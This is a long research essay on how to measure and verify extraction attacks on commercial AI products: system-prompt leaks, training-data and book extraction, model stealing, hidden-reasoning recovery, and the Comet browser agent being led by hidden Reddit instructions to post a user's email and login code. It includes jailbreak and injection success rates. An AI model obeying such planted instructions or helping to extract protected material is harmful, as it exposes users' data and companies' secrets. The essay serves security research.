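| Codex 5.1 Max | 4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 39 |

The tool also recorded an extraction rate of 84% and a prompt injection success rate of 91% with Gemini 3 Pro. It obtained the full system prompt on the first attempt. Valbuena warned that anyone who can talk to an OpenClaw agent can obtain its system prompt, tool settings and memory files.

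The person who runs an agent can check what it revealed against these files. If the text matches, one run is enough to prove that this installation can leak. The large gap between scores of 2 and 39 also suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. But only repeated runs would show how much a model's score varies by chance, and the gap between 2 and 4 may not be meaningful.

If the reported rates are shares of attempts, OpenClaw resisted about 16% of the extraction attempts and 9% of the injections. A plain average of the two would be 12 or 13, so the score of 2 isn't the percentage of attacks resisted. ZeroLeaks must weight the results in some other way, perhaps by how much each successful attack revealed.

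The Decoder doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 84%. If 16 of 19 attempts succeeded, the true rate for that set-up could reasonably lie between about 62% and 94%. With 840 successes in 1,000 independent attempts, the range would be about 82% to 86%. Either range would apply only to attacks on that one installation, so it wouldn't show what share of installations leak.

Whether an agent leaks its instructions by revealing them also depends on who is asking. The agent's owner arguably has a right to see them, and an agent that complies may be working as intended. It is a leak if a stranger gets the same answer, so the risk depends on how many strangers can reach the agent. The Decoder also reports that a user of the social network X scanned the internet and found 954 installations with an open connection port, many without any login.

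Multiplying 954 by 84% would not give the number of leaking installations, because some of the 954 required a login, owners may have used other models or added defences, and an agent behind an open port may not answer a stranger. To estimate how many customers' agents leak, researchers would need to take a random sample of real installations, get each owner's consent to an attack, and plant a canary in each one.

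## Extractions confirmed by public text or by the company

A canary can only prove a leak of material that a researcher can put into a product. A model's training text and parameters are already in the product, so anyone who extracts them needs another copy for comparison. The training text may be on the public web, but only the company has the parameters, and companies have occasionally agreed to check an extraction against them.

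### Matching ChatGPT's output to public datasets

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT and now long out of date. They found a kind of input that made the model stop responding like a chatbot and produce text resembling ordinary web pages. OpenAI kept the training data secret, so the researchers built a substitute from four public datasets compiled for training language models. It came to nine terabytes after they removed duplicate documents.

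The researchers counted an output as extracted training text if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens, roughly 38 words, that appeared word for word in this collection. The passage also had to be varied enough to rule out blank space and lists of numbers. To make the search practical, they indexed every position in the collection, sorted by the text that follows it, so a program could look up a passage like a word in a dictionary. Building the index and running all the searches took one large machine three weeks.

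Researchers spent $200 on queries and extracted over 10,000 different passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. Others contained people's contact details.

In response to ordinary requests, only 0.02% of the tokens ChatGPT produced belonged to a copied passage, a smaller share than for the smallest model with undisclosed training data that the team tested. But *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, the team's account for general readers, reports that the share was over 5% in the attack's strongest configuration.

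The researchers discovered the attack on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI worked with them on a mitigation, but a reporter for The Decoder still got the attack to work on a version of the model in Microsoft's cloud (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*).

### How a match can mislead

Nasr and colleagues chose the 50-token limit by checking news articles written after one of the datasets was compiled. Excluding direct quotations, they found no overlap with the dataset longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

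A simple calculation shows why length is such good evidence, and where it fails. Suppose that at each step a model has probability q of choosing the same token as a particular passage. Its chance of matching 50 tokens in a row is

P = q⁵⁰

If q is 0.5, the chance is about one in 10¹⁵. If q is 0.9, it is 0.5%, and if q is 0.99, it is 60.5%. Almost no prose is that predictable, but some other text is, such as the alphabetical list of countries and the sequences of dates among the passages extracted from ChatGPT. A model could write these without having memorised any particular page, but there are probably too few of them to affect the main result.

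If a model reproduces a paragraph from a novel, it may have learned the paragraph from a review that quoted it. The match then proves that the model memorised the paragraph, but not that the company trained it on the novel. A very long match is less likely to come from a review, since reviews don't quote whole chapters.

The tester can also cause a false match by putting the passage in the request, since the model can then repeat it. An agent with web search could find the passage online and copy it, so a tester would need to switch search off or record what the agent read.

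### Why the count is a lower bound

If false matches are rare, the quantities are related like this:

training text matched ≤ training text in the output ≤ training text memorised

Matching outputs against public text misses some of the training text in them because no public collection contains everything OpenAI used. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 on the web, while the automatic check had found only 70. Some of the difference arose because the manual search also accepted near-verbatim copies, but the collection was clearly missing a lot of text.

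A failed match therefore doesn't prove that the model made something up. When outputs appeared to contain personal details, matching against the collection confirmed them in 85.8% of cases. In the other 14.2%, the model may have made up the details or reproduced real ones from pages that the collection lacked.

The gap between what a model outputs and what it has memorised can be much larger. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, gave gpt-3.5-turbo all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked it to finish them. It produced the exact ending only 3.5% of the time, although it had produced all of these passages under attack. A closely related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation finished 75% of them. A test that only asked ChatGPT to continue known documents would have missed nearly all of the memorised passages.

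Lower bounds are also a poor basis for comparing models. From equal amounts of output, the researchers matched about 13 times as many different 50-token sequences for Mistral 7B as for Falcon 7B, two open models of the same size. They thought the difference was too large to come from the collection of public text alone, but one of its four datasets was a subset of Falcon's training data. Neither model's full training set was public, so nobody could say how much text the check had missed for each.

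### Whole books from four products

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used public text to test whether commercial models would reproduce entire books. Judges in two American copyright cases had noted that the plaintiffs offered no compelling evidence that the models produced copies of their works. In August and September 2025, the researchers tested four models that newer ones have since overtaken: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3.

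The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more and joined the replies together. They supplied no other text from the book. Gemini and Grok complied at once. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak that resubmits altered versions of a request until one succeeds.

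Models make small slips over tens of thousands of words, so an exact match would have been too strict. The researchers instead calculated near-verbatim recall. A program finds every run of words that the book and the output share in the same order. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words, and discards anything shorter than 100. Both rounds also require the gap to be about the same length in the two texts. The score is

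near-verbatim recall = matched words in the remaining passages / words in the book

Words in the gaps don't count. For example, if a model copies 90 words, changes the next five and copies another 60, the measure counts 150 matched words. If it changes 12 words instead of five, the measure counts none, because neither passage reaches 100 words by itself.

This test is much stricter than the similarity scores that studies of system prompts use. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* kept the characters and imitated the scene but scored zero.

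These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Product | Near-verbatim recall | Jailbreak attempts | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 821 | $1.37 |

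Chance can't explain a matching passage of several thousand words. Even GPT-4.1's 4.0% represents about 3,200 words.

Claude also reproduced three other books almost completely. PPC Land's *Stanford researchers extract entire copyrighted books from AI models* gives the scores as 97.5% for *The Great Gatsby*, 95.5% for *1984* and 94.3% for *Frankenstein*. These scores were exceptional, as most runs on the 11 books still in copyright scored 10% or less. The researchers had also chosen most of their 13 books because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised them, so the scores are very weak evidence of how an average book would score.

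Ahmed and colleagues warn repeatedly against reading the table as a ranking. They used different settings for each product, choosing those that extracted the most text. Gemini's 76.8% was the best result from nine combinations of two settings, and the others did noticeably worse. GPT-4.1's score was low partly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more of the text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, but this also meant giving the model more of the book.

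*Finetuning Activates Verbatim Recall of Copyrighted Books in Large Language Models* gives another reason to treat a low score as a lower bound. In that study, further training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led models to recite books by more than 30 unrelated authors, while further training on synthetic text had almost no effect. The models must have memorised those books earlier. Models from three providers had also memorised the same parts of the same books, with a correlation of at least 0.90. If that holds more widely, products may differ less in what they have memorised than in how readily they repeat it.

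Ahmed and colleagues included a control that *Just Ask* lacked, a target with nothing to extract. They used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended. None of the models could continue its opening. However, the researchers only asked for more text when a model passed this first step, so the control never tested whether the 100-word rule would wrongly count passages in a long continuation as extracted.

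### When the company checks the answer

Model parameters have no public copy to check an extraction against, so Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, asked OpenAI for permission to attack its models and then for help in checking the results. They attacked five models, the only ones in commercial use for which they had advance permission.

The target was the last layer of the model, which turns its internal calculation into a score for every token it could produce next:

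scores = W × g(p)

Here g(p) is a list of h numbers that the model computes from the prompt p, and W is the last layer, a grid of numbers with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The number h, called the hidden dimension, is the model's width and roughly indicates its total size. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand.

Every list of scores is a mixture of the same h columns of W, so at most h lists can be independent, and any further list is a combination of the earlier ones. Researchers who collect more than h lists can therefore find h by counting the independent ones. OpenAI's service revealed only a few scores at a time, so assembling the lists took up to several million queries for the smaller models, but these were cheap.

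| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. For ada and babbage, the researchers also compared the extracted layer with the real one. The two can't match number for number, because an opposite change earlier in the model can cancel out a change to the last layer and leave the scores the same. The researchers therefore found the single h × h transformation that brought the extracted layer closest to the real one and measured the remaining error, which was at most about 0.0007. In their tests on open models, random weights gave an error of about 0.02.

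Those tests on open models also show why outside confirmation is valuable. The attack found the size almost exactly for five models, but for GPT-2 Small it returned 757, while the published size is 768. The researchers had the model's weights, so they could check, and they found that GPT-2 Small uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions. With a closed model, an outsider could not have distinguished this result from an error in the attack.

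OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the size of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. The researchers agreed, chose not to extract those models' full last layers, and deleted all the data from the attack. Readers therefore have to trust OpenAI and the researchers about those models. They have good reason to, since most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor, and one member worked at OpenAI.

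OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to the notes with the researchers' code, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, one of their tools stopped working on OpenAI's service on 3 March 2024.

Some results can't be scored without the company's help. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of how to evaluate model stealing, gives the example of an efficiency score that divides the number of queries by the number of weights in the model. Companies usually keep the number of weights in their commercial models secret.

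In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues infer the number format that OpenAI and Google models use internally. Their abstract mentions no confirmation from either company. Confirmation matters less here than it would for a long hidden text, because the method only has to distinguish four formats and anyone can try it on open models whose format is known.

### Anthropic's training document and partial checks

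In late 2025, a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a long document about its own character and values. He first suspected that the model had made it up. He regenerated the text ten times, and according to the account Willison quotes, the only difference was one missing remark in brackets. Willison still held off reporting it because nobody had confirmed it.

Amanda Askell, an ethicist at Anthropic according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, then confirmed that the text was based on a real document used to train Claude. She added that the extractions were not always accurate but that most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new constitution* that Anthropic published the full document in January 2026. The document is over 35,000 tokens long.

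The consistency rule correctly indicated that the ten near-identical outputs reflected a real text, but it did not show where the text came from. Claude had learned it in training, although it first appeared as a supposed section of the system message. A tester relying on consistency alone could easily have reported it as a leaked system prompt.

Askell's confirmation was also much less exact than OpenAI's. She gave no measure of accuracy, and she said Anthropic was still revising the document. If a sentence in Weiss's text differs from the published version, the model may have reproduced it incorrectly or Anthropic may have changed it.

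A company can also unintentionally provide a partial check on an extraction by reporting token counts. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, recovered hidden reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer, from services run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They had no true copy to compare it with, so they used the number of reasoning tokens the companies reported for each request. They assumed these counts were exact because the companies bill by them. On 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely followed the reported count for most inputs.

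This rules out short summaries and makes it unlikely that the text was entirely invented, because an invented text would have to be about the right length for problem after problem. It doesn't check the wording, so a paraphrase of similar length would pass. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee an exact copy.

### Why an agent's system prompt is harder to confirm

Neither approach is easy to apply to system prompts. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on commercial AI services, states that simple text queries reliably extract system prompts, including from products in use. Checking the extracted text is harder. A prompt usually exists only on the company's servers, so failing to find the text on the web does not show whether it is real.

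An extracted prompt can match a public copy word for word without being the prompt the product is running now. Collections of leaked prompts are on the web, and companies may train newer models on them. A model could then reproduce an old prompt from its training data, perhaps one from a competitor's product. That would be a false positive in a study of system prompts, although it would be a correct result in a study of training data. A match can rule this out only if the matching passage was written after the model's training data ended.

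Companies also have less reason to confirm a prompt, since doing so would assure attackers that it is genuine. OpenAI let the researchers publish sizes only for models it had retired, and Anthropic already planned to release its training document, so these confirmations revealed little. Some developers did confirm their prompts in the 2026 survey of application stores, but developers who reply to researchers may not be representative. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all acknowledged the findings on books, but an acknowledgement shows only that a company received the findings, not that it confirmed them.

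An agent's retrieved documents and memory vary, so the company would also need a record of exactly what the model received during the attack to know which text to check.

A company could make the comparison itself and release only a score. OpenAI did something similar when it confirmed the size found for gpt-3.5-turbo but did not allow anyone to publish the number. Outsiders would have to take the company's word for the result, and the company might agree only to tests it expected to pass.

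## Products that change during a study

Products keep changing, so a study that runs for a month may test several versions under one name. If a company confirms that an extracted prompt is accurate, this shows only what the product was running at the time.

### Parts that change without notice

Changes to system prompts are the easiest to document, because Anthropic publishes a dated history of the core prompt for its Claude website and apps. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic added a line about rude users to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts on 19 November 2025. Both models kept their version numbers, so a tester who recorded only the model's name would have missed the change.

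Some changes to a system prompt could affect the results of an extraction test. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with a prompt that forbids reproducing song lyrics, poems or passages from books. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) shows that the prompt also tells the model to keep declining reworded versions of a refused request for the rest of the conversation. If researchers repeated Ahmed and colleagues' book test in the Claude app, they might well extract less from Fable 5.1 than from Fable 5, even if both models had memorised the same books. Anthropic changed the model and the prompt together, so researchers couldn't tell from the app alone which was responsible. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that these prompt updates don't apply to its API, so researchers could compare the two models there without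 this prompt.

Tool descriptions and prompts also change between releases. Claude Code 2.0 came out in September 2025 with a new model and revised tool descriptions. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, a 2025 comparison with the earlier version, shows that Anthropic removed 88 lines from the descriptions and added 70, so the total fell only from 869 lines to 851. OpenAI's Codex CLI 0.128.0, which Willison described on 30 April 2026, added a goal-setting feature and two hidden prompts that the program inserts at the end of a turn.

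According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude's memory changed on 10 July 2026 from a daily summary to separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. An attack on the memory before the change therefore had a different target from the same attack after it. With the new design, a test conversation could also alter the memory the tester is trying to extract.

Companies also change what their products let through, as OpenAI did in March 2024 after Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack. But filters can be hard to recognise from outside. In July 2025 a user found that Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's chatbot on a $300-a-month plan, didn't show its system prompt, although ordinary Grok 4 did. Willison first reported this as a protective measure, then added that it might be a display bug, because the page failed to show text containing certain markup tags. A tester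 might therefore have mistaken a display bug for resistance to extraction.

The company can also change which model answers. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the French edition of its page for the Opus 5 prompt of 24 July, explains that safeguards redirect some Fable 5 requests to Opus 5. The safeguards cover areas such as cybersecurity and trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The share could be much higher in a study of extraction attacks, which aren't average requests. The model that receives the redirected requests has probably changed too. If the safeguards were in place when Fable 5 launched on 9 June, flagged requests must have gone to another model at first, because Opus 5 wasn't out yet.

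Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of the requests that reach Fable 5 and 20% of those that reach Opus 5. If the safeguards redirect 30% of the requests, the measured rate is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

If Anthropic then relaxed the safeguards so that they redirected only 5%, the rate would rise to 58%, though neither model had changed. Rerouting can also lead a tester to score a real leak as a failure, because text leaked by Opus 5 won't match Fable 5's published prompt. A careful reader might notice the mistake, because the Opus 5 prompt names the selected model and includes a passage about redirected requests.

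### How often prompts change

Public records give a rough idea of the pace, but they count different things.

| Record | Period | Count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's core Claude prompts | July 2024 to at least June 2026 | 29 versions across all models | Other versions of the prompts are unpublished |
| xAI's Grok prompts | Mid-July 2025 | At least 3 edits | The record omitted at least one line that xAI had used |
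| Claude Code | 17 April to 22 June 2026 | 59 releases | A release may leave the prompts unchanged |

The count of 29 prompts comes from Flavio's *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*. That is slightly more than one a month, but many were the first prompts for new models. The history of Haiku 4.5 is more useful for a study that stays with one model. Its original prompt is dated 15 October 2025, and Anthropic changed it twice in the next 95 days, on 19 November and 18 January 2026. Willison described the model's page in September 2026 and mentioned only the October and January versions. Either he left out the November change or the published history no longer shows it as a separate entry.

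Switching to another Claude model might not have avoided the January change, because Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* has an entry for the same day.

The published prompt is also only part of what the model receives. Anthropic publishes one version, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use other versions. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that the published prompt doesn't mention. The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to a separate block of instructions. This is another unconfirmed extraction, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

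xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that someone had changed the prompt of the company's bot on X without authorisation, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The xAI repository covers the Grok chat assistant as well as the bot. In mid-July Willison recorded an edit instructing Grok not to base its answers on Elon Musk's stated beliefs, another about sources that describe Grok, and a later addition to the second. But when xAI explained why Grok had posted antisemitic messages that month, it blamed a line that was missing from the repository's history. Willison attributes such gaps to manual updating. A tester who finds a mismatch with the repository therefore can't assume that the extraction is wrong.

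Anyone can recover Claude Code's prompts from the installed software. *Claude Code System Prompts*, an archive kept by the software company Piebald, covered 157 versions on 17 April 2026 and 216 by 22 June, a gain of about nine versions every ten days. At that pace, a two-week study would span 12 or 13 releases. The archive can also grow for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. On 12 June, the number of prompts it listed rose from 350 to 515 because Piebald had improved its coverage.

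The strongest match in *Just Ask* was between an extracted Claude Code prompt and Piebald's copy. Because releases are so frequent, anyone repeating that comparison needs the version numbers of both texts. Without them, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from an extraction error or an ordinary update.

Some hidden text changes every day, so two accurate extractions made on either side of midnight would differ. On 15 August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without supplying a system prompt. It gave the right answer, so the service must have supplied the date itself.

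### Testing for a change behind an API

Heavy users sometimes notice a change before they can document it. In *cchistory*, Zechner (2025) describes noticing changes to Claude Code's prompts because Claude began using its tools differently. But a few odd answers may be due to chance. A statistical test compares many answers from two dates to check whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

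*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) sets out the choice as

H₀: θ₀ = θ₁ (no change)
H₁: θ₀ ≠ θ₁ (a change)

where θ₀ and θ₁ are the model's parameters on the two dates. The aim is to keep two kinds of error low, which are raising an alarm when nothing has changed and missing a real change. The study lists changes to the system prompt among those a service may undergo, though its theory covers only changes to the parameters.

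*You've Changed* (2025) compared OpenAI models by having each one write 2,000 fictional reviews, 100 for each of 20 types. It measured linguistic features of each review and tested whether the distributions of these features differed between models. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so it also works on closed products.

A tester who can run a trusted copy of the model can also compare its answers with the API's, using a method that *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) develops. The basic idea is to put a question to the copy nine times and to the API once, then sort the ten answers by a score, such as how probable each answer is under the copy. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land in any of the ten places. Over 200 questions, about 20 of its answers should come last. If 40 do, that is 4.7 standard deviations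 above the expected number, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the substitute model. If a fraction w of the answers comes from that model, the difference in any average shrinks to w times its full size. The number of answers needed to detect it then grows by a factor of about 1/w², which is 25 when w is 0.2. A change to the product while the tester is collecting answers, a problem raised in *You've Changed*, dilutes the difference in the same way. If the change comes after 80% of the answers are in, only the last 20% reflect it.

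*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluated an earlier test for model substitution, set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. When a provider substituted another model in 20% of cases, the test detected this only about 5% of the time, no better than chance. It also did badly when the provider compressed a smaller model instead of replacing it. Even when every response came from the compressed model, the test usually detected the change little more than 5% of the time.

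*API-TAIL* (2026) reports much better results. It detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost only cents in API charges, and met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints. The method first adjusts for temperature, which controls how random the answers are, because honest providers may run the same model at different settings. It then counts the answers that are still unusual for that model, because in an average the ordinary answers would mask them. However, testers must score the answers on their own hardware, which presumably rules out closed models such as Claude.

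None of these tests solves the problem for an extraction study, since a new rule about secrecy might not change the fictional reviews. Rerouting makes the problem worse. The rank-based test is meant to use questions that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't single them out. But on Fable 5, ordinary questions would go to Fable and flagged attacks would go to Opus 5. The monitor could correctly report that Fable hadn't changed while the attacks were reaching a different model.

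Daily monitoring also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days. A tester can lower the daily rate to about 0.17%, but will then need more answers to detect a real change.

### Comet before and after its fixes

Even when a tester has asked for a change, as with a security fix, its effect can be hard to establish. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a flaw that Brave found in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. When a user asked Comet to summarise a page, hidden instructions in a Reddit comment could make it collect the user's email address and a one-time login code, then post both as a reply.

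| Date in 2025 | What happened | Comet's apparent status |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave found the flaw and reported it | Vulnerable |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix | Not yet retested |
| 28 July | Brave retested and found the fix incomplete | Vulnerable |
| 13 August | Brave ran its final test before publication | Apparently patched |
| 20 August | Brave published its findings | Apparently patched |
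| Later | Brave tested again and sent a new report | Not fully fixed |

A survey that tested Comet only on 13 August could have listed it as safe. Chaikin and Sahib don't explain the last reversal. Perplexity may have changed the product again, or the August test may have missed a weakness that was still there.

They also don't give the number of attempts. An attack that works 20% of the time will fail every attempt in about a third of five-attempt tests. To be 95% confident that an attack's success rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 failures and no successes, and even that result would apply only to the attack tested. On 1 October Brave reported another flaw to Perplexity, involving instructions hidden in screenshots, and made it public on 21 October in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025).

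### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Sometimes a product becomes unavailable during a study. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it on 12 June because of US export controls. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves* reports that the government had banned foreign governments, companies and individuals from using the model, and that Anthropic cut off everyone's access to comply. According to a source close to the company, officials had earlier given Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

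A study with weekly tests on 9, 16, 23 and 30 June would have completed only the first. The remaining tests could have gone ahead in July, but the product might have changed by then. The government had acted after Amazon reported that its researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards, so Anthropic had an obvious reason to tighten them before bringing the model back. Results from before and after the suspension should stay separate unless there is evidence that Anthropic didn't tighten the safeguards.

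### Correcting for a change with a reference attack

A tester can measure the effect of a product change by repeating one reference attack, unaltered, throughout the study. Suppose attack A succeeds 80 times in 100 in week one, and attack B succeeds 60 times in 100 in week two. The reference attack, also run 100 times each week, succeeds 70 times in week one and 50 in week two. Its success rate fell by the same 20 percentage points that separate A from B, so a change in the product may explain the difference between them.

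| | Week one | Week two |
|---|---|---|
| Attack under study | A: 80% | B: 60% |
| Reference attack | 70% | 50% |
| Advantage over the reference | 10 points | 10 points |

The corrected difference is

(80 − 70) − (60 − 50) = 0

so A's apparent advantage disappears. The fall in the reference attack is about three standard errors, too large to dismiss as chance, and it suggests that the product became harder to attack between the two weeks.

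A could still be better or worse than B. Before the correction, the 95% range for A's advantage is about 8 to 32 points. Afterwards it is about −18 to +18, which is wider because the reference results have random error of their own. Running the reference attack 1,000 times each week would narrow the range to about 13 points either way.

The correction also assumes that the change affected all three attacks by the same number of points. If the company had blocked the trick the reference attack uses, correcting for its fall would make B look better than it is. The comparison also depends on the scale, since B is slightly ahead when the results are expressed as ratios to the reference (1.14 for A and 1.20 for B). Researchers should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results and use several reference attacks that work in different ways.

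A better approach is to run A and B in the same weeks, in random order. A change in the product then affects both, and neither is tested only on days when the product is easier to attack. A reference attack is still useful because it shows whether the product changed and lets later researchers compare their results with earlier ones.

### What to record

A published rate should come with enough detail for someone else to work out which product it describes.

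| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date and exact time of every attempt, with the time zone | The unauthorised Grok change happened in the middle of the night |
| Model name and software version | Claude Code can have a new release almost every day |
| Account type and settings | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy behaved differently, and web search changes Claude's prompt |
| Region | Governments can restrict a model for some users and not others |
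| Route, including the app or API, any reseller and any fallback model | Anthropic's published prompt updates don't apply to its API, and safeguards may redirect a request |
| Raw outputs, including refusals and error messages | Other researchers can rescore them, and can distinguish a refusal from an outage or a suspended account |

A model's version number can stay the same when a product's prompt changes. Anthropic's identifier for Haiku 4.5, for example, ends in the date 20251001, but the model's prompt in the Claude app changed at least twice after that.

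Saving raw outputs, rather than only similarity scores, can also help researchers date a leak when other records are missing. For example, the Opus 5 prompt of 24 July mentions that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, so a genuine extraction containing that sentence can't be from June.

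## Access, terms of service and the law

A tester who repeats each query ten times, or runs a reference attack every week, may need to send thousands of messages. The company that runs the product decides how many messages an account can send. It can also close the account, and it may have grounds to sue. Researchers choose their products and attacks with these limits and risks in mind, which affects the leakage rates they publish.

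### Message caps, prices and identity checks

The 2026 survey of application stores sent each attack query ten times. With five queries, a survey of that size would need

1,200 applications × 5 queries × 10 repeats = 60,000 messages

or 10,000 on each of the six platforms. At ten seconds a message, one script could send them all in a week. But if a platform allows each account 100 messages a day, its share alone will take 100 days, and the product may change several times before the end.

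Some specialised products are much stricter. OpenEvidence is an American company whose chatbot answers doctors' medical questions. According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), members of the public can ask two questions a week, so sending five queries ten times each would take 25 weeks. Healthcare providers can ask unlimited questions but must register with a ten-digit number that the US government issues. The public version also uses a model trained on a smaller dataset, so a tester without a medical licence would be measuring a different product.

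Price is usually less of an obstacle. At one cent a message, the whole survey would cost $600. Long outputs cost more. In the study of books, extracting a single novel from Claude cost about $120.

A tester can avoid most of the 60,000 messages without changing any verdict. Under the seven-in-ten rule, a query has passed after seven matching leaks and has failed after four replies without one. An application also needs only one successful query to count as leaking. Suppose 85% of the applications leak on every attempt and the rest never do. The 1,020 leaky ones need seven messages each, and the other 180 need four for each of the five queries:

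1,020 × 7 + 180 × 20 = 10,740 messages

This is 18% of the original total. The drawback is that most applications would never receive the queries at the end of the list, so the survey would provide little data on them.

Opening extra accounts would also speed up the work, but it can break providers' rules. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese magazine that summarised several providers' account rules in October 2026, reports that OpenAI can disable a ChatGPT account for evading access limits or not completing an identity check. Anthropic can block a Claude account created from an unsupported region. Google can restrict access to Gemini after repeated violations, and in some cases this affects the person's whole Google account, which for many researchers includes their email.

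A researcher in a blocked region might use a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. This breaks the rules and can later look like concealment. When OpenEvidence sued a competitor, it listed VPNs and accounts under false names among the ways it believed the competitor had hidden its activity.

### How suspension distorts the results

Even a small risk of suspension adds up over a long study. If each message has a one-in-10,000 chance of triggering a suspension, an account has only about a 37% chance of sending 10,000 messages without being suspended.

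The risk of breaking terms of service or the law gives researchers a reason to prefer attacks that look harmless. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers may choose more benign prompt attacks over more dangerous ones, and that many wait to see what happens to the first people who try something. The evidence comes from the writers' informal discussions with each other and their colleagues, so it shows that the concern exists but not how many studies it has changed.

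The effect on a leakage rate can be large. Suppose a tester plans 500 messages with an aggressive attack that works 60% of the time and 500 with a cautious one that works 20% of the time. The expected overall rate is 40%. After 100 aggressive messages the provider sends a warning, and the tester drops that attack to save the account. The expected rate is now

(100 × 60% + 500 × 20%) / 600 = 26.7%

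although the product has not become any safer. Sending the two kinds of message in random order would help. If the provider then closed the account after 200 messages, the tester would have about 100 of each, and the estimate would still be close to 40%, give or take about six points. Reporting the two attacks separately would help too.

Random order doesn't solve the problem if the provider reacts to leaks rather than to attacks. If a filter detects hidden text in a reply and closes the account at once, the tester can never collect seven leaks from one application. Under the seven-in-ten rule, every application on that platform would count as secure, even if all of them leaked on the first attempt. A study therefore needs to report when each suspension happened and which attack was running.

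### The disabled ChatGPT account of October 2026

In October 2026 news sites reported that OpenAI had disabled the account of a security researcher who uses the name log4j on X. The original source is a series of posts by log4j. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan" chỉ vì làm việc này* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, log4j lost the account on 23 October, about two days after posting about how to take full control of their own Samsung television. OpenAI's email gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason, without naming any activity, and included an appeal button. log4j denied using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and described the work as reverse engineering, taking finished software apart to see how it works.

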